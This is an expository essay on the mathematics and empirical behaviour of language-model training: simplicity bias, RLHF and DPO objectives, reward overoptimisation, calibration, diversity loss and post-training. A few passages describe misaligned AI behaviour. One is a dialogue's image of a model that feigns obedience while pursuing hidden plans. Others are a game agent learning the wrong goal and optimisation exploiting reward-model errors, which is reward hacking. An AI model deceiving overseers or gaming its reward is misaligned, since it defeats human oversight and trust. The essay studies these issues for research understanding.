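Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of this kind, about 3 × 10³⁸. If they were all equally likely, random weights would almost never produce the same function twice. The researchers measured each function's complexity by how well its list of outputs compressed. In the experiments, some simple functions appeared repeatedly, and even the most frequent complex functions appeared far less often than the most frequent simple ones.

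Training doesn't sample weights at random, so this doesn't yet explain what trained networks do. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reached a given function about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the data. In work published in 2025, Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by changing the scale of the random starting weights. The networks still fitted the training data, but they generalised worse when the true function was simple. This is good evidence that the bias matters, although it comes from networks far smaller than a language model.

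Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. Any flexible method with a mild preference for simple solutions should behave similarly, and an old type of theorem limits how badly it can go wrong. If a model has a description of *K* bits, in a code that someone chose before seeing the data, and the data consist of *n* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

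error rate on new data ≤ error rate on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, *K* is about 112 billion and *n* is 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens. If the tokens were independent, the error rate of the model's most probable next token would be at most about 8 percentage points higher on new text than on its training text. But tokens from the same document are far from independent. If *n* is instead the number of documents, 9.7 billion after filtering, the last term is about 2, and the guarantee is worthless because no error rate can exceed 1.

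The formula shows that a description counts as "simple" in this field if it is short compared with the amount of data. Even a description of 112 billion bits can qualify.

Simplicity bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would find the model simple. The simplest function that fits complicated data must still contain the data's irregularities. Suppose a model can give the birthdays of a million people. Each date takes about 8.5 bits and is unrelated to the person's name. No description of the model could be much shorter than a megabyte, because anyone with a list of the names could use it to reconstruct all the dates. Irregular verbs and the plots of novels add to the total. This minimum is far below 14 gigabytes but well beyond a few pages of rules.

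Networks don't always learn a short rule when one exists. Addition has a short general method, but the Llama 3 model that Nikankin and colleagues studied used thousands of heuristic neurons for small sums.

### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

Some researchers argue for complexity without counting bits. They class neural networks as complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another. In traffic, for example, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the extra capacity attracts new drivers and the congestion gets worse. Ecosystems and financial markets also tend to respond to interference in ways that nobody intended.

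Networks have some of the same features. During training, the best adjustment to one weight depends on all the others. Networks often learn redundant copies of a function, so removing one copy may change little. Larger models sometimes show behaviour that smaller ones do not. If the classification is right, engineers can't make a model safe just by checking its components one by one.

One objection is that drivers and traders are adaptive agents, whereas a neuron only computes a number. The weights also normally stay fixed after training, so the same context gives the same next-token distribution, apart from rounding differences, however many people have used the model since.

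Supporters of the comparison accept that neurons are not agents, but one of their replies is that groups of neurons might become adaptive even if single neurons are not. They liken this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of the brain's activity seems to resist attempts to remove it. This is speculative. Their stronger argument is that a model belongs to a larger system that does adapt. Users look for prompts that get around the model's restrictions. If writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style may spread, enter the next training corpus and become harder to dislodge.

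A model with fixed weights can still adapt its behaviour within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model often answers better after a few examples in the prompt, and that it can respond to corrections. It doesn't retain any of this in its weights for the next conversation.

The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about models in use than as a description of a network on its own. It can also easily become circular. If "complex" partly means "hard to understand", it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Most of the standard examples also describe a single intervention, whereas developers can measure the result of a change and try again.

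### Naming a failure before it happens

Trying again is less reassuring if nobody can predict the failures. Davis's characters argue about this in a second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Simplicia brings up a video game program trained by reinforcement learning to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program often went to the right-hand edge anyway. She isn't surprised, because going to the coin and going right had the same result in training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to produce the intended behaviour. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. He thinks anyone who understood language models would see thousands of similar problems in them, and that with sufficiently powerful systems developers will have to identify the failure beforehand.

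Both are partly right. Anyone who looked at the training levels could have noticed that the coin was always at the right-hand edge, so the rewards could not distinguish running right from going to the coin. But nobody could tell from the rewards which rule the program would learn. Simplicity bias suggests running right, which probably takes less machinery than recognising a coin, though that is easy to say in hindsight. For a language model, it isn't feasible even to list the coincidences in trillions of tokens of training data.

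Simplicia similarly asks Doomimir what testable prediction follows from his comparison of language models to an alien actress who plays an obedient character but has plans of her own. He replies that there may be none that is safe to test, since a con man may repay a $5 loan in order to get a larger one. This worry is coherent, but it makes his theory very hard to check.

Simplicia also has some evidence that training tolerates mistakes. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one. If the noise is spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two of the twenty noisy labels, so the correct digit has three labels in total and each wrong digit has two. She wonders why errors by human raters should do more than reduce performance a little. Doomimir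 worries about systematic errors, where raters tend to make the same mistake. The wrong label can then be the most common one, and the experiment no longer applies. Simplicia admits she doesn't know whether to trust the experiments or the thought experiments.

Results from real language models don't clearly favour either character. McCoy and colleagues predicted some of GPT-4's weaknesses, but the reversal curse surprised the people who found it.

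## What does human feedback do to the distribution?

The pretraining loss does not determine what a network will do with text it has never seen. For human feedback, by contrast, a one-line formula gives the best distribution over replies, given the starting model and a score for every possible reply. For an ideal training run, the formula gives a precise version of Shanahan's claim that human feedback leaves a model of human text "slightly skewed".

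### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an influential early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid raters read a post with two summaries and chose the one they thought was better. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Many of the choices must therefore have been close.

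To turn choices into scores, the team assumed that every reply has a reward *r*, and that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one two units higher wins 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If raters choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. It can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

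The reward model is a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of a next-token distribution. The team trained it on up to 64,000 comparisons, adjusting its weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Reinforcement learning then made the language model more likely to write summaries with high scores. Raters preferred the resulting summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

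### The best trade-off between reward and change

If training only maximised the average reward, the ideal model would give all its probability to the single highest-scoring reply for each prompt. Everyone who asked for a poem about autumn, for example, would get the same poem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model.

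The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from (normally one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is in nats. Written out over all possible replies *y*, the objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

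To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever number *Z* makes the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum.

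Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each starting probability by its multiplier gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

| β | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average reward | Divergence from the start (bits) |
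|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 3.32 |

A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Transformers never output an exact zero, but the practical effect is similar. A reply that starts out a billion times less likely than another needs a reward 20.7β higher to become equally likely.

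*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives nonzero probability to every reply the starting model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in a formal sense, because at β = 0.1 the probability of the first reply falls from 60% to about one in 80 million.

The formula applies to whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. To follow the formula, it would have to multiply each token's starting probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might continue from that token, and then renormalise. The first word of a reply would therefore depend on how the reward model is likely to score the finished text, hundreds of tokens later. Pretraining does not train the model to choose words this way. Real replies have far too many possible continuations for anyone to compute these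 averages, so the formula describes the target but gives no practical way to work out what the target model would write.

Fine-tuning can change the next-token distributions only slightly on average and still make the replies unrecognisable. A divergence of 10 nats (14.4 bits) is enough for the new model to always write a kind of reply that the starting model writes once in 22,000 attempts. If the replies are 500 tokens long, that divergence averages only 0.03 bits per token.

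### Rewards as evidence

Bayes' rule also multiplies starting probabilities by a set of factors and renormalises them. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the starting model as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief. In the worked example at β = 1, the evidence favours the third reply over the first by 7.4 to 1. The last step of the derivation, which fits a model by minimising its divergence to the updated belief, is called variational inference.

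They prefer this reading because it separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution may not represent what people want, or training may not reach it. They also argue that the divergence matters more than maximising reward. Maximising reward without a penalty ruins the model, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well.

"Evidence" is a loose term here, though. Ordinary evidence has a definite strength, but developers set the strength of the ratings by choosing β, and halving it makes the same ratings count twice as much. The ratings also carry no information about how people write, so the new distribution isn't a better estimate of the source that pretraining approximated. It is closer to a guess at what that source would contain if authors wrote mostly what raters like. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why the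 average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing the settings.

Pretraining and human-feedback training also minimise divergences in opposite directions. Pretraining minimises D(P‖Q), which becomes very large if the model neglects any part of the corpus. Human-feedback training minimises D(π‖π*), where the model comes first, and neglecting part of the target increases this divergence much less. At β = 1, a model could drop the first reply, rescale the other two, and end up only 0.47 bits from the optimum. A network that can't match the whole target may therefore fit only part of it.

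### Using the formula backwards

Reinforcement learning is expensive. The larger summarisation model, with 6.7 billion weights, needed about 320 days of processor time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to DPO, that skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the equation in the derivation that expresses a reply's reward through the change in its probability. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the unknown *Z* cancels, leaving

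r(A) − r(B) = β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]

Developers can now adjust the language model directly to make the raters' choices probable. In the worked example at β = 1, the second reply's log ratio is ln(0.38/0.30), or about 0.23, and the first reply's is ln(0.28/0.60), or about −0.77. The log ratios differ by 1, as do the two rewards.

The KL penalty no longer appears in the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the comparison with the starting model. The protection is weaker than this description suggests, because the loss depends only on how much the two replies' probabilities have changed relative to each other. Suppose both replies start at 10%, and training reduces the preferred one to 5% and the other to 1%. The loss falls even though the preferred reply has become less likely. The lost 14 percentage points of probability have gone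 to replies that no rater compared.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that if the data contain one verdict per pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. The fitted rewards then drift towards infinity, and a fixed β can't hold the model near its starting point. A variant called identity preference optimization uses a different loss to deal with this.

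### Learning what a rater would write

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe preference learning itself as density estimation. They assume each rater has an implicit distribution *p* over replies and prefers A to B with probability p(A)/[p(A) + p(B)]. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with exp(r) in place of *p*, so with enough comparisons a reward model recovers the rater's distribution. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three possible replies correspond to implicit probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At β = 1, the optimum is the product of the starting model's distribution and the rater's, renormalised.

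So text prediction and fine-tuning on human feedback can both count as estimating a distribution. But the estimate from feedback is right only if the model of how raters choose is correct. Dumoulin and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't.

One of their examples has two raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. The data don't record who made each choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first rater's distribution is 90% iced, 9% lukewarm and 1% hot, and the second's is the reverse. If each rater makes half the comparisons, iced and hot coffee each beat lukewarm only 50.5% of the time, because the two raters' choices nearly cancel out. A model fitted as if there were a single rater gives each drink a probability of about a third, although both raters' distributions give lukewarm coffee only 9%.

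The same thing happened with language. The researchers simulated one rater who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50, and trained a small language model on their mixed preferences. It wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater would. When the preferences came from a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers managed to separate two unidentified raters in a toy problem, but not in the language experiment.

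The choice rule also favours short texts, because every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. A simulated rater whose own distribution consisted of long sentences preferred short ones 97% of the time. Adjusting the rule for length reduced this to 5%. Real raters tend to prefer slightly longer replies, so the unadjusted rule can't accurately describe how they choose.

### What happens beyond the peak

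Developers don't usually reach the optimum, and some leave out the penalty that defines it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. In the runs with a penalty, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. With β at zero the optimum is total collapse, so their models stayed usable because training ended long before reaching it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think has no KL penalty either. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse but doesn't remove it, and developers have to tune it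 carefully.

The reward model also makes mistakes. The OpenAI team asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Training against such a model will favour length even when it doesn't make a summary better.

The worked example shows how an error like this grows. Suppose the third reply is long-winded and deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The true average reward starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.38 at β = 1, because training also favours the second reply, which is good. It drops to 0.27 at β = 0.5 and almost to zero at β = 0.1, while the average reward given by the reward model keeps rising as β falls.

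*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported this inverted U in human ratings. The team trained several models against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths. Raters preferred the lightly trained models to the starting model, but their approval fell as the penalty weakened. At the weakest penalties, people tended to like least the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

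Gao and colleagues measured the curve in detail. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the people. Its verdicts served as the training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one. With *d* for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

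d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

d(a − b d) for best-of-n

Best-of-n means drawing *n* replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 replies and correctly predicted the results for 60,000. If the small models' errors had been ordinary independent noise, the true score would have grown more slowly than expected but never fallen. The decline means that heavy optimisation finds replies where the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way.

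DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

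More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-weight judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 replies to each test prompt and reweighted them by exp(r/β), which applies the formula for the optimum directly, without training a language model. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted just as well.

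Their theory explains the slow growth. In a simplified setting where true rewards follow a bell curve, comparisons can identify good replies only among those compared, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. The theory also implies that a divergence of two nats can raise the average true reward by at most two standard deviations, and that raising it by four takes at least eight nats.

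### Confidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Pretraining rewards matching frequencies, and according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

A small calculation shows why we might expect this. Suppose a model faces many similar questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and it can't tell which questions are which. Pretraining teaches it to give A a probability of 70%. If fine-tuning then rewards it with one point for each right answer, choosing A 70% of the time earns 0.58 points per question, while always choosing A earns 0.70. Without a penalty, the optimal probability for A is 100%, even though A is wrong on three questions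 in ten. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal probability is 99%.

Huang and colleagues measured the change in five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, each pair a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model answered about 22,000 factual questions. They grouped the answers by the probability the model had given them and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.26 and 0.40 for the tuned ones.

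After tuning, wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times more common. The increase wasn't only due to the tuned models giving more confident answers overall. The share of answers above that threshold that were wrong rose from 4% in the base version of Mistral-7B to 25% in the tuned version.

The paper attributes most of this to changes in the weights, but its own figures don't really support that. Chatbots receive questions inside a template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The researchers removed the template from three tuned models and counted the confident errors again:

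| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat template, about half of Mistral's increase in confident errors remained, but only a third of Qwen's and 15% of Llama's. The weights clearly matter, since every tuned model still made at least four times as many confident errors as its base version, but most of the increase for Qwen and Llama appeared only in the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* mentions a related effect, in which tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

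The type of training also affects calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident. Further training can partly reverse this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.034 for Qwen3 models, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Asking a tuned model to state its confidence in words can also give better estimates than its probabilities, although *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these statements tend to be overconfident too.

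### Variety

Human feedback can make replies more alike even when nobody asks for less variety, the reward model is perfect and the penalty is in place. Raters tend to favour text that the base model already finds likely, even when the replies are equally correct, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). If this preference adds β ln π₀(y) to each reply's reward, the multiplier exp(r/β) gains an extra factor of π₀(y), so the optimal probabilities are the starting ones squared and renormalised. Starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

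Karouzos and colleagues looked for the training stage at which variety disappears in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models. They drew 16 replies to each prompt, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the diversity remaining after each stage as a percentage of the base model's. The Think model writes out its reasoning, the Instruct model answers directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

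| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | – | – | 93% |

The largest losses of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token prediction and involves no rewards. Karouzos and colleagues think the cause is the data, since Think learned from the written-out reasoning of just two other models. A network that accurately estimates a narrow distribution will produce narrow output. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which in theory leads to total collapse, reduced diversity very little and slightly increased it in Think. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning began from Think's fine-tuned model and used different data, but it is still evidence against blaming human feedback, or reward maximisation in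 general, for most of the loss in these models.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, about 60% on mathematics problems, and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. Creative writing has no wrong answers to exclude. The 16 stories written for each prompt included about seven distinct ones for the base model and fewer than three for Think and Instruct, but an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

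Tuning seems to reduce variety at least as much in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion weights, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned versions were much less varied, and in most of the tests the larger ones were less varied than the smaller ones. The effect isn't universal, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that, depending on the model and dataset, output can also be more varied than the human text it is supposed to match.

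A tuned model may still have information about the wider distribution even when its answers no longer reflect it. Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure of this method to post-training, which leaves the model's probabilities far too concentrated when it gives a single answer. Asking the same kind of model to write down the percentage for each answer works better.

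## How much do the later stages add to the pretrained model?

In the ideal formula for human feedback, training only changes the probabilities of replies that the starting model could already write. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper about fine-tuning on very little data, applies a similar idea to the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use in conversation with a user.

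If this is right, a few examples should be enough to get a pretrained model to follow instructions. LIMA fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant, and the model followed instructions well. Other researchers got good results by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has, or by writing a careful prompt without changing any parameters.

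Critics replied that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Some took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples, and found that it kept improving on many tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that the supporting studies had shown only that superficial methods work to some degree. It proposed counting knowledge as superficial if a model can acquire it by retraining only its last layer, which turns a list of numbers into token scores. Mathematical reasoning isn't superficial by that standard.

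### Measuring the difference in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with description length. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. They then define a second quantity the same way, except that the program can use a particular model's weights without counting them towards its length. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

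A program that solved school maths problems without a language model would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The hypothesis is now that a short program is enough for many such tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the team built programs in several ways and kept the shortest they found for each score. Some programs put a few examples in the model's prompt. Others fine-tuned the model on a stored set of examples before answering, or added a small set of extra weights. The team compressed the stored examples by arithmetic coding, using the model's own predictions, and counted their compressed size.

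One of their tests was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They used three open models taken from the end of pretraining, before any mid-training. Without help, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of the program was its Python script, which takes 2,832 to 3,704 bits in the methods that could produce a program this short, so the examples took up less than 200 bytes. A program of about 150 kilobytes scored 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better.

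Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. With the pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, they could reach at most 67.6% on GSM8K, using a program of about 5 million bits. With the finished model, making the program longer than 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. The pretrained SmolLM3's score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, about the size of a complete new set of weights.

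On this measure, post-training mainly makes existing abilities much easier to reach. But the best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, so the pretrained model might have reached 82.8% with a program that nobody found. The post-training data also included the training sets for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which could explain part of the effect, because a program doesn't need to supply examples that the model has already learned from. The comparison also includes the effects of mid-training, which greatly improved the smaller Olmo 3 model's mathematics, so the gains shouldn't all be attributed to post-training.

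The definition leaves out the software libraries that run the model, which is reasonable when comparing programs that all use them. It also leaves out the work of finding the program, which can be hard even if the program is short, just as a 16-character password is hard to guess. The definition doesn't set how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial. The team found no principled cut-off, so it reports the whole trade-off between length and score.

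Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but the changes contain little more information than the fine-tuning data, because anyone with the original model, the data and the training code can reproduce the new weights. The largest fine-tuning dataset in the study comes to only about 30 million bits. By comparison, other researchers have compressed such changes to about one bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for SmolLM3.

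### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the change much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random adjustment to the model's weight matrices, and many layers share the same numbers.

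The model scored 91% when 13 numbers were trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, and 83% when the same numbers were trained with supervised fine-tuning. Training 120 numbers raised the scores to 95% and 84%, respectively.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines. In the text, the model scores 76% before this training, which would make the gain from reinforcement learning 15 points. In a table of results from a different training setup, the model scores 88.2% before this training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. By that baseline, the gain would be less than four points, and supervised fine-tuning would have made the model worse. The table's baselines come from another team's paper, so the discrepancy may be due to a difference in prompts or grading.

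On the six harder maths benchmarks in the table, the model averaged 40.3% before this training, 50.1% with 13 numbers trained, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training the 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

This model had already learned to follow instructions, so we can't infer from the experiment how small a change would turn a base model into an assistant. The result also depends on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved when fewer than five numbers were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

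They also suggest why reinforcement learning can work with so few numbers. A written solution contains hundreds of tokens, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them, including wording that has nothing to do with being right. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt. Training on GSM8K involved 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The experiments fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly.

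### What a few bits can do

Adding "Answer in French" (16 characters, or 128 bits) to a prompt changes nearly every word of the reply. The instruction contains no French because it only has to select something the model can already do.

Picking out a behaviour that occurs in one reply out of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes out its working in one reply out of 1,000, and gets 90% of those replies right and 20% of the others. An update needs only about 10 bits to make the model always write out its working, which raises its accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own result, the knowledge may already be in the weights and the 13 numbers may mostly change the style, for example by making the answers longer.

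The size of an update also limits what it can add. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is enough to store about 24 birthdays at 8.5 bits each, so they can't have added a body of mathematics that the model lacked.

None of this makes the finished model simple. A 545-byte program gets 72.2% only because it is used with a model that has 32 billion weights. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, nearly all of a chatbot's complexity is already in its base model, so a short description of the later stages leaves most of that complexity unexplained.

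### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The method therefore needs no human raters or reward model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use it for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming.

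In a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem. The algorithm then gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two out of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

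If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although these are the problems where it most needs to improve. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. The ideal formula keeps a reply with zero probability at zero, and in practice a very rare reply may never get a reward either.

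### Could the base model already do it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, proposed a way to check whether this training adds abilities or only makes answers the base model could already give more likely. They used pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt will solve it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

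An invented example with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse as *k* grows:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

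Yue and colleagues found this reversal across mathematics, programming and problems that include images, in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems.

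They concluded that the training they examined makes correct answers more likely without adding new reasoning. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions from a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every *k*.

Later work found the same pattern on a small scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) collected 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

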